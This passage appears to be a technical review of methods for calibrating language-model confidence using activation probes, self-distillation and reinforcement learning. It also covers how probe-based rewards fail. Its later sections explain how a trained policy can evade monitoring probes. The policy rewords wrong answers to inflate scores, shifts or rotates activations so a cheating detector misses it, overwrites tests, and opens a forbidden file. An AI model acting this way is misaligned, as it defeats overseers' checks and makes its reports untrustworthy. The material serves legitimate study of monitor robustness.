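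In the second phase, the group gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its rescaled probability from the first phase affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty or content did. In the fourth phase, the group prompted the model to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention then depended about equally on this threshold and on the first-phase probability.

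Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Raising the internal signal made the model more willing to answer without making it better at answering, and a reward for high internal confidence could do the same.

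The group also fitted linear probes to Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in its rescaled probability. They were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the rescaled probability itself. The correctness signal added almost nothing to predictions of abstention beyond what the two confidence measures predicted (AUROC 0.51).

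An AUROC of 0.59 is far below the 0.948 in the table above, but the two results don't really conflict. SimpleQA was also the hardest set for Xi and colleagues' probes, with an AUROC of 0.70 on Qwen and 0.63 on Ministral. In addition, Gemma chose its option immediately, so its activations could not reflect any written reasoning. Still, the result shows that activations can hold a lot of information about a model's confidence but little about whether it is right. In that case, training the model to state its internal confidence would make its stated confidence more faithful but hardly more useful.

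### Agents and choosing between human and AI answers

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested internal signals on coding agents that take up to ten turns per task. One method is a linear probe on the agent's activations at the end of each action, averaged over the task. Another measures how far the activations move from step to step. They compared these methods with two that use only the agent's outputs, one based on token probabilities and the other a classifier based on how the outputs develop over the task. They did not include stated confidence in the comparison.

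The nine settings paired three models with three kinds of task. One of the internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine, and the action probe alone beat both output-based methods on AUROC in eight. But an output-based method had the lowest ECE in six of the nine.

Some of those six wins mean little. On Python tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 after calibration, but an AUROC of only 0.52. The agent succeeded on 35.6% of these tasks, so predicting 35.6% every time would give a Brier score of 0.229, almost the same as the token probabilities' 0.230. They were well calibrated because they barely varied. The action probe had a higher ECE, 0.040, but its AUROC was 0.784 and its Brier score was 0.179. In other settings, the output-based methods were competitive. On SQL tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the output classifier had an ECE of 0.023 and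 an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.038 and 0.837 for the action probe.

Better confidence estimates don't always lead to better decisions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used confidence estimates to choose between a human answer and an AI answer on safety-related questions. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of 3,957 questions and committees of three people on 62.5%, while a perfect choice between them would have been right on 78.0%. They tested internal signals on a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, using probes and separately trained confidence estimators. None of these methods consistently beat always using whichever source was better overall.

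Output-based confidence did no better. Across 260 configurations with other models, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than the better single source. Choosing well also requires knowing when the human is right, and there is little reason to expect a model's activations to contain that information.

### Probe-guided self-distillation

People who use a model through a text interface cannot see its activations, so a probe is no use to them directly. Xi and colleagues' solution, probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), trains the model to state the probe's number itself. For Qwen3-14B, it works as follows:

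1. The model writes 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, each with its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe reads the activations between the reasoning and the answer, and gives each response a score.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with that score, both after the answer and wherever it appears in the reasoning. In the City of Culture example, 85 becomes 66 in both places, and the wrong answer, York, stays.
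4. A filter looks for a response whose wording fits its new number, since "definitely true" would clash with a confidence of 35. It starts with the response whose score is closest to the average for the question. It rejects responses with conflicting confidence numbers, and keeps the first one that a second language model rates 5 out of 5 for coherence.
5. The group fine-tunes the base checkpoint, an earlier version of the model from before its instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the responses that remain.

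One variant gives every response to a question that question's average probe score. This discards the differences between answers to the same question, where the probe is weakest.

The table shows average results for Qwen3-14B on the three question sets not used in training. ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model's final confidence number directly on right and wrong answers, using a loss based on the Brier score and no probe.

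| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Copying the share of right answers | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD from the finished model | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |
| Probe-SD from the base checkpoint | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD with question averages | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

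The new confidence numbers account for nearly all of the calibration gain. When the group fine-tuned on responses with their original confidence, ECE was still 0.522. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 27.9% with Probe-SD, but it rose just as much without the new numbers, so the accuracy gain comes from starting at the base checkpoint. On Ministral, ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 with question averages.

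The fine-tuned model also inherits the probe's failure to detect some errors. On multiple-choice questions where it gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, its stated confidence averaged 0.69, about the same as the probe's reading for the original model.

ConfTuner's results make it harder to argue that a probe is necessary. Starting from the same finished model, ConfTuner did better than Probe-SD on all three measures on these unfamiliar questions, though the small difference in ECE may not hold up because it comes from a single ConfTuner run. Probe-SD's numbers are more consistent, however. When a response also stated a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases for ConfTuner and 0.1% for Probe-SD.

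### Why a less accurate label can teach better

The best argument for training on an internal signal comes from a comparison with the method in the third row of that table, which labels each question with the share of the model's 20 answers that were right. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on those labels had twice the ECE of the one trained on probe readings, even though the labels were more accurate. On Qwen, a share based on ten answers had a typical error of 0.077 as an estimate of the model's true accuracy on a question, compared with 0.187 for the average of ten probe readings.

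Xi and colleagues separated the order of the labels from their values. Labels with the probe's order and the accuracy labels' values gave an ECE of 0.145, while labels with the accuracy labels' order and the probe's values gave 0.233. So the benefit came mostly from how the probe ranked the responses. Of that benefit, measured as the difference in Brier score, 92% came from questions that the trained models almost never got right.

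Their explanation is that the probe's reading depends only on what the activations encode, so a model can learn to reproduce it from the question and its own reasoning. The share of right answers also depends on things the activations don't encode, which a model can only memorise question by question. In support of this, on training questions the models almost never got right, those trained on accuracy labels missed their own targets by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for those trained on the probe's order.

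This is plausible, but the group tested it only on Qwen, and it depends on the base checkpoint encoding the relevant information the same way as the finished model. It also doesn't mean that outcomes are poor training signals in general, since ConfTuner used them and did well.

In the same project, the group first tried reinforcement learning on outcomes, and it went badly. They did several GRPO runs on the finished Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest, 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so this is weak evidence against RLCR. The result does fit the problem Wang and colleagues described, where a policy rarely samples low confidence and so is rarely rewarded for it. Probe-SD avoids this problem by writing low confidence values into the training text.

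### Why copying puts little pressure on the probe

By the time fine-tuning starts, the probe has finished its work. On Qwen, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $y_t$ are the tokens of the relabelled response, and $w_t$ is 3 for the final confidence number and 1 for everything else. The probe's score appears only as a number already written into $y$. If that number is 66, it stays 66 whatever happens to the model's wording or activations, so training has no way to push it up.

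Suppose the probe reads 20 points too high whenever a response claims to have double-checked the answer, and one response in a hundred does so. If the model is trained to copy the probe's readings, about 1% of the training examples carry an inflated number, and the claim stays about as common as before. If reinforcement learning rewards high readings instead, responses containing the claim score above average, so the model learns to make it more often, and more of the readings are inflated.

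The filter in Probe-SD selects somewhat for responses with higher probe readings. On Ministral, only about 19% of responses with a reading below 0.2 passed, and filtering raised the average reading from 0.636 to 0.672. But Probe-SD filters only once, before training, and never runs the new model's responses through the probe for another round of filtering.

Xi and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's stated confidence with the probe's readings of the original model, and found a correlation of 0.91 across TriviaQA questions and 0.76 across SimpleQA questions. The fine-tuned model has clearly learned to imitate the probe. However, they do not report reading the fine-tuned model's activations, with either the old probe or a new one. It is therefore still unknown whether the old probe would work on the fine-tuned model, and whether that model's stated confidence matches its own internal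 confidence, as faithful calibration requires.

### Rewarding agreement between words and probe

A natural next step would be to use reinforcement learning to reward the policy when its stated confidence is close to a probe's reading of its activations. As of December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have done this, though there may be one elsewhere. Cacioli's 2026 work, which Xi and colleagues cite as parallel to theirs, also trains stated confidence to match a probe's reading, but with supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues include an internal score in the reward, but they compare it with the outcome, and their policy produces no stated confidence.

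Liu and colleagues come closest, using GRPO to reward a small gap between the confidence the policy states for each sentence and a reference value for its internal confidence. A second term, based on the Brier score, ties the stated confidence to factual correctness. They weight the terms so that an unfaithful response never gets a higher reward than a faithful one.

The reference value comes from repeated samples, not from a probe. This fits *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which defines a model's internal uncertainty as how likely it is to generate conflicting answers. This kind of target requires extra sampling, but it depends only on what the model writes, so changing the model's representations without changing its outputs cannot alter it. If the developers keep updating the target during training, the model could still shift it by giving the same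 answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right.

An agreement reward may also be less necessary than it seems. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained with the same reward as RLCR reported much lower confidence in its wrong answers after training. Based on activations at the confidence token, the authors argue that the model already had a weak internal signal and that training mainly changed how it put this signal into words. If they are right, a reward on outcomes can teach a model to report its internal confidence without exposing a probe to training. Their evidence fits this account but doesn't rule out that training also strengthened the signal or that the model learned to use other cues.

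An agreement reward would also need safeguards. Its simplest form would be $-(c - \hat{p})^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat{p}$ is the probe's reading. If the policy states 95% and the probe reads 40%, the policy can get the full reward by lowering its stated confidence to 40%, as intended, or by changing its wording or activations until the probe reads 95%. It could also get the full reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, if the probe reads zero on that answer. Adding an outcome reward would discourage deliberately wrong answers, but it would not stop the policy from raising the probe's reading on answers it already gives.

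## How a probe enters the reward and what it puts pressure on

The effect of a probe-based reward on a model depends largely on the formula that turns the probe's score into a reward, which model's activations the probe reads, and whether training can adjust those activations directly.

### Three formulas for the reward

Here $s$ is the probe's score, treated as the chance that the answer is right, $z$ is the outcome, and $c$ is the stated confidence. Developers can reward a high score ($s$), a score that matches the outcome ($-(s-z)^2$), or a score that matches the stated confidence ($-(c-s)^2$). The table applies these formulas to the earlier history question, where the model gave a wrong answer with 95% confidence and the probe's score was 40%.

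| What the policy does | $s$ | $-(s-z)^2$ | $-(c-s)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer as before | 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Finds the right answer, and the probe reads 80% | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Rewords the wrong answer so that the probe reads 80% | 0.80 | −0.64 | −0.02 |
| Keeps the wrong answer but states 40% | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0 |

If the reward is $s$ or $-(c-s)^2$, the model gets exactly as much for rewording the wrong answer as for finding the right one. Only $-(s-z)^2$ distinguishes the two, and it requires an answer key.

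Prasad and colleagues reward corrections with $s$, and a penalty based on a probe for bad behaviour uses the same formula with the sign reversed. The policy can raise $s$ by giving better answers, but a text exploit is easier. If it is free to choose its subject, it can also stick to claims so safe that the probe is bound to score them highly. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing good practice tasks, points out another problem: a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same score to everything the policy writes. The policy then has very little to learn from.

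Xu and colleagues use $-(s-z)^2$, where $s$ comes from a confidence estimator. A policy can earn this reward honestly by writing reasoning that helps the estimator judge whether the answer is right. Wording that shifts the score can help too. If the policy writes more hesitantly when its answer is doubtful, and $s$ falls as a result, $s$ becomes more accurate. But the policy can also exploit the reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer that the estimator scores at zero. Xu and colleagues remove this incentive as RLCR does, by adding the outcome $z$ to the reward.

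With the reward $-(c-s)^2$, an honest policy moves its stated confidence towards the probe's reading but, as noted earlier, moving the reading towards the stated confidence raises the reward just as much. A policy can also earn the full reward by keeping both constant. If it states 70% every time and writes in a uniform style that the probe always reads as 70%, its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

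### Three ways to connect the probe

Developers can add the probe's score to the training loss and let gradients pass through the probe. Backpropagation then computes how to change each weight so that the activations score better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models this way to be less harmful and more honest.

With live reading, the probe still scores the policy's own current activations, but the training algorithm treats the score as a number from an outside grader. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used live reading to penalise a model for cheating on programming tasks.

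In frozen reading, the developers feed the policy's text through an unchanging copy of an earlier model and apply the probe to that copy. Prasad and colleagues do this, as does *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. It requires an extra pass through a second model for every rollout. Xu and colleagues' estimator is also a separate model, so it works much like a frozen reader while the policy trains, but they update it between rounds.

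In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a "frozen probe" has fixed weights but reads activations from a model that is still changing. Frozen reading also fixes the model that the probe reads.

### Deriving the difference

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$, and $R(\theta, y)$ the reward for that text. The reward depends on $\theta$ whenever the probe reads live activations, because the same text produces different activations once the weights change. The expected reward is

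$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(\theta, y)$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) + \nabla R\,\bigr]$$

The general form goes back at least to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). We call $R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ the text term because it makes high-reward texts more likely, and $\nabla R$ the reading term because it changes the reward of a fixed text.

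| Connection | Text term | Reading term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | kept | kept |
| Live reading | kept | not zero, but the algorithm drops it |
| Frozen reading | kept | exactly zero |

Standard policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, use only the text term. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL* that this assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. The assumption is true with frozen reading, where the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, but false with live reading, where the score of a fixed text can change from one update to the next. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that this change is at most a constant times the distance the activations have moved, which is zero for a frozen encoder.

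The reading term is not harmful in itself, and Zhang and colleagues keep it on purpose. They train a model to grade text, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the predicted and true grades. The reading term moves the predicted grade directly towards the true grade. On Qwen3-32B, their method raised the correlation between predicted and true grades by 8.4 points over supervised fine-tuning.

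What the reading term does with a probe depends on the formula. For the three formulas it is

$$\nabla s, \qquad 2(z-s)\,\nabla s, \qquad 2(c-s)\,\nabla s$$

With a reward of $s$, the gradient through the probe raises the reading on every answer. With $-(s-z)^2$, it raises the reading on right answers and lowers it on wrong ones, which trains the activations to encode correctness. With $-(c-s)^2$, it moves the reading towards the stated confidence. The stated confidence is sampled text, so only the text term can change it, and only when the policy writes a different number. This is rare if the policy nearly always writes 95%. A reading of 40% would therefore probably rise to 95% long before the stated confidence fell to 40%, so $-(c-s)^2$ is a bad reward to use when gradients pass through the probe.

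### What happens to the probe under each connection

Fel and colleagues tried all three connections on one task. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was also in a file it was told not to open. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score for forbidden file access from the reward stopped this under all three connections, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

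The original probe's balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through it, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other connections. A retrained probe reached at least 0.97 in every case. The comparison between live and frozen reading is imperfect because the frozen reader was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B.

A second experiment compared passing gradients through a harmfulness probe with using the same probe's score only as a reward. With gradients, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. With the score only as a reward, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. After 400 updates with gradients on Mistral-7B, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. These are single runs, but the gap is large and appeared on both models tested.

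Refitting the probe during training solves only part of this problem, because it improves the model's behaviour but does not preserve the original probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models' activations soon shifted beyond what a fixed probe could detect, and the models stayed harmful. Updating the probe after every step reduced harmfulness substantially, and a freshly trained probe could still detect the concept afterwards. The new behaviour was sometimes odd. One model, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe deteriorated with or without this refitting.

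Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, made a similar comparison without reinforcement learning. They either put the probe's score in the loss and backpropagated through it, or used the score to rank pairs of responses that the base model had already written, which amounts to frozen reading. The probe used in training ended with an AUROC of about 0.98 with the ranked pairs and about 0.95 with its score in the loss. This fits the pattern, but the difference is small, the training methods differ in other ways, and they ran each only once.

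Computing the probe's score from a frozen copy of the model protects the score from changes in the policy's activations, but training can still improve the score by changing the text. When Fel and colleagues kept training against a harmfulness score from a frozen copy, the answers eventually became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

### The same outputs from different activations

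A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can fail while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the activation for some answer is $h = (1, 0)$. The probe has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so its score is the first number in the activation, $w \cdot h = 1$. The next layer applies weights $u = (2, 3)$ to the same activation and computes $u \cdot h = 2$.

Now rotate the activation by a quarter turn, to $h' = (0, 1)$. With its old weights, the next layer would compute 3. But rotate those weights by the same quarter turn, to $u' = (-3, 2)$, and it computes

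$$u' \cdot h' = (-3)(0) + (2)(1) = 2$$

The result is the same as before for every activation, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. But the old probe now scores $w \cdot h' = 0$. The activation still contains the information, since a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ would score 1. The same outputs can therefore come from different representations, and no test of the model's text could detect that the score had dropped from 1 to 0.

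The same method works in full-sized language models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to compress them. Many models divide each activation by its length between layers, and a rotation doesn't change that length. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation $Q$ in general. The weights that write an activation are multiplied by $Q$, and the weights that read it are multiplied by $Q^\top$ to undo the rotation. As *ARO* (2026) notes, the rotated model matches the original exactly only if the embeddings, every layer and the output head share one rotation.

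Training against a probe can produce such a rotation only through the reading term. Turning by an angle $\varphi$ leaves the probability of every text unchanged, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ has no component in that direction and the text term doesn't push the weights that way. The turn does change the probe's score, which is $\cos\varphi$, so the reading term pushes as soon as $\varphi$ differs from zero. A penalty on the score would increase the rotation, and a reward for a high score would undo it. This is the clearest case for leaving out the reading term.

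Real changes in representation are more complicated than a rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the change. A large rotation also doesn't always break a probe. Fel and colleagues tracked the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. On Mistral-7B, this direction turned by about 50 degrees even under frozen reading, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. With thousands of dimensions, the averages can move a long way while the probe's direction still separates the two groups.

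### The dispute over indirect pressure

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much dropping the reading term protects a developer. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that policy gradients put no direct pressure on a model to produce misleading activations. A probe penalty can make some texts rarer, but no part of the update trains the model to write the same text with different activations. They also found that representations drifted during reinforcement learning even without a probe in the reward, and that adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

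In the logic experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, for example, which also had no probe in the reward, the probe's scores shifted upwards but mostly kept their order. The effect of such a shift depends on the reward formula. If every rollout on a question gains the same amount, GRPO subtracts that amount along with the group average, so the shift has no effect when the reward is $s$. The same shift distorts the two squared formulas because they compare $s$ with something outside the probe.

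The opposing argument is that the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Suppose that one weight $a$ controls two things: the probe's score is $\sigma(a)$, and the policy adds the sentence "I checked this" with probability $\sigma(a)$. At $a = 0$, both are 50%. If responses with the sentence earn 0.1 more than average and the others 0.1 less, the expected text term is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.5) = 0.05$$

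Training therefore increases $a$, which raises the probe's score on every response, including those without the sentence, even though the update contained no gradient of the score. There was no pressure toward the rotation because it left the text unchanged, but there is pressure toward this change because it alters the text along with the activations. Experiments are needed to find out how often changes that mislead a probe also make rewarded text more likely, since this can't be derived from the algebra.

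Wong and colleagues provide the best evidence for indirect pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the test function, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe detected cheating. To measure drift, they ran the probe on the trained and original models' activations for the same text and compared the scores. The model first learned a text exploit, cheating in ways the probe had never detected well. Once cheating was common, the activations also changed, and the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

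Two details suggest that the drift was a response to the penalty and not just a side effect of learning to cheat. It was strongest at layer 22, where the probe was, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9. It also did not occur when the group discarded flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, even though the model still learned to cheat through text exploits. The policy learns from different rollouts in that setup, so it isn't a perfect control, but the lack of drift is hard to explain if cheating alone moves the activations.

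In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, by contrast, computing the reward from live rather than frozen activations seems to have done no extra damage. The original probe ended with the same AUROC either way, 0.84 on Mistral-7B and 0.85 on Llama-3-8B.

The two sets of results may both be right, because the tasks differ in how hard it is to score well honestly. Fel and colleagues' model could refuse a harmful request while losing almost no reward. Wong and colleagues' model solved only about 20% of its programming problems before training, so cheating remained an easier way to score. When they mixed in easier problems, 60% of the unpenalised runs ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hard set. Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, argues more generally in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path,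 so training puts much less pressure on a probe when there is an acceptable alternative to fooling it.

Nanda finds training without gradients through the probe less concerning, but thinks it could still break the probe, and says it's unclear how much harder that would be. A commenter on the post guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse, because what a model learns might fool many probes, not just the one in the reward. So far, the evidence on activations doesn't favour this guess. In Fel and colleagues' runs with gradients through the probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, whereas in Wong and colleagues' runs without them, the drift stayed close to the layer with the probe. Exploits in the text may carry over more widely. When Wong and colleagues replaced the probe with a language model as judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training,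 and that of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%.

Drift on identical text would be evidence that indirect pressure is not negligible if it is clearly larger than in a matched run with no probe in the reward, and larger than in one with frozen reading, where moving the activations does not increase the reward. It would be reassuring if the original probe held up as well as in those control runs, but only if the runs were long, with a strong penalty and a task that is hard to do honestly. If only one response in 10,000 gets past the probe, a short run may never sample it, while a long one can sample and reinforce it. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness comparison includes the frozen control but covers only 50 updates, with one run per setting. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with ten runs per setting on a much more tempting task, so their finding of drift should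 probably carry more weight for long training.

Probe design also matters. Wehner and Fritz note that models deliberately trained to evade probes have succeeded against some designs but not others.

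## Training the policy and a confidence estimator in turns

Iterative Policy-Estimator Training (IPoET), which Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in September 2026, is the closest published case to a calibration reward computed from hidden states. It rewards a policy when a confidence estimator correctly predicts whether the policy's answers are right. IPoET produced somewhat better confidence estimates than the same kind of estimator trained without feedback to the policy, but most of its advantage over stated confidence comes from using an estimator rather than from that feedback.

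The hidden states come from the estimator, a second full model with the same architecture as the policy. The estimator takes the policy's response as text input, and the method doesn't examine the policy's activations. The policy doesn't output a confidence level, so the user gets the estimator's.

### The training loop

1. The policy trains with GRPO on ordinary outcomes, which also teaches it a stable output format.
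2. The policy answers training questions, and a checker marks each response right or wrong. The estimator learns to predict these marks by minimising its squared error.
3. With the estimator frozen, the policy trains on a reward that includes the estimator's score.
4. With the policy frozen, the estimator trains again on fresh responses, at a fifth of its earlier learning rate for HotpotQA and a tenth for mathematics.

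Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, but in the main experiments each happens once. The policy therefore trains against a single version of the estimator, and the refitted estimator changes only the confidence that users receive.

With $s$ for the estimator's score and $z$ for the outcome, the reward in step 3 is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + z - (s - z)^2$$

Apart from the format term, this is the RLCR reward with the estimator's score in place of the stated confidence. The invented rollouts below show what it favours. Xu and colleagues do not divide by the spread of rewards within a group, so the last column is the weight each rollout gets in the policy update.

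| Question | Outcome | Estimator's score | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.63 |
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.48 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.72 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.16 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

With an outcome reward, the policy would learn nothing from question 2, because every answer is wrong. IPoET's reward still makes the policy more likely to give the wrong answer that looks wrong. The policy has no answer key for a new question, so it can only keep making its wrong answers look wrong if its text reflects whatever signs of doubt it has.

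The outcome term protects accuracy less reliably here than in RLCR. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward without the format term is

$$2ps - s^2 = s(2p - s)$$

An RLCR policy can always state $c = p$ and get an expected reward of $p^2$, which is never negative, but an IPoET policy's score comes from the estimator, and its expected reward is negative whenever that score is more than twice $p$. If the estimator gives 80% to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.16 on average, while an obviously wrong answer with a score of zero earns 0. A badly overconfident estimator could therefore teach the policy to give obviously wrong answers to hard questions. This probably didn't happen much, because accuracy on the training task held up in all four of the group's main runs.

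### Results

This table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on HotpotQA. The last three columns are averages over six benchmarks unlike the training data.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | AUROC, other | Brier, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, stated confidence | 62.2% | 0.523 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.518 | 0.357 | 0.358 |
| RLCR | 61.0% | 0.596 | 0.244 | 0.100 | 0.646 | 0.204 | 0.171 |
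| RLCR, trained as long as IPoET | 65.3% | 0.606 | 0.263 | 0.205 | 0.690 | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| RLCR, then estimator | 61.0% | 0.753 | 0.201 | 0.081 | 0.719 | 0.207 | 0.224 |
| Outcome reward, then estimator | 62.2% | 0.757 | 0.195 | 0.087 | 0.724 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| IPoET | 63.3% | 0.800 | 0.184 | 0.107 | 0.738 | 0.170 | 0.146 |

Comparing the last two rows tests the reward, since both use an estimator but only IPoET feeds the estimator's score back to the policy. AUROC and the Brier score improved on HotpotQA, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.03 in a bootstrap test over the questions. That test doesn't cover variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. ECE got worse on HotpotQA, from 0.087 to 0.107, but improved on the other benchmarks, from 0.184 to 0.146.

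The other three settings used mathematics problems from BigMath, the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or both.

| Setting | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | AUROC, other | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | RLCR | 73.7% | 0.625 | 0.184 | 0.115 | 0.600 | 0.282 |
| | Outcome reward, then estimator | 74.4% | 0.862 | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.684 | 0.217 |
| | IPoET | 74.2% | 0.878 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.698 | 0.206 |
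| Llama, HotpotQA | RLCR | 59.1% | 0.603 | 0.248 | 0.121 | 0.674 | 0.217 |
| | Outcome reward, then estimator | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.746 | 0.180 |
| | IPoET | 64.6% | 0.781 | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.737 | 0.182 |
| Llama, mathematics | RLCR | 50.6% | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.165 | 0.616 | 0.219 |
| | Outcome reward, then estimator | 53.8% | 0.789 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 0.616 | 0.235 |
| | IPoET | 56.5% | 0.824 | 0.152 | 0.061 | 0.622 | 0.226 |

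IPoET had the best AUROC and Brier score on the training task every time, but the gains are uneven. For Llama on HotpotQA, the Brier score improved by 0.010, but most of that could reflect higher accuracy. The same change in accuracy would have improved the Brier score by 0.008 if every answer had been given the model's average accuracy as its confidence. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the same model's AUROC fell slightly. For Llama trained on mathematics, RLCR's stated confidence had a better Brier score on unfamiliar benchmarks than either estimator.

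Even with a second model to run, IPoET took 500 seconds to answer and score 1,000 HotpotQA questions, compared with 555 for RLCR. It was faster because the estimator scores a response in one pass, while an RLCR policy has to write out an analysis of its uncertainty. But the developer has to keep two large models in memory.

### Where the lead over stated confidence comes from

With Qwen, IPoET's AUROC on HotpotQA is 0.204 higher than RLCR's. Fitting an estimator to the outcome-trained policy, without feedback, accounts for 0.161 of that gain. Across the four settings, the estimator without feedback accounts for 79% to 95% of the gain in AUROC on the training task.

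In earlier work, RLCR's stated confidence outperformed Damani and colleagues' estimators, mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the overfitting described earlier. Their own estimator's Brier score on held-out HotpotQA questions improved at first and then got worse, and overfitting worsened its score on unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.184 to 0.258. RLCR scored 0.204 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, so whether an estimator beats RLCR can depend on when the estimator's training stops.

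Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the results on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the two estimators that Damani and colleagues trained scored 0.27 and 0.32. An overfitted estimator would be expected to score about that. Stopping at the right time may be harder than it looks, though. Xu and colleagues chose a short training budget because doubling it hardly improved the score on held-out HotpotQA questions. That budget also gave 0.184 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, the best score of any budget tested. A developer who looked only at held-out questions from the training task might well have trained for longer and ended up with a worse estimator for other tasks.

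The size of the estimator's lead also depends on how well RLCR does. The group's RLCR result on HotpotQA looks fair, since Damani and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.58 there with Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.17. It matched IPoET's Brier score without an estimator, although it was also right more often (65.6% against 62.3%).

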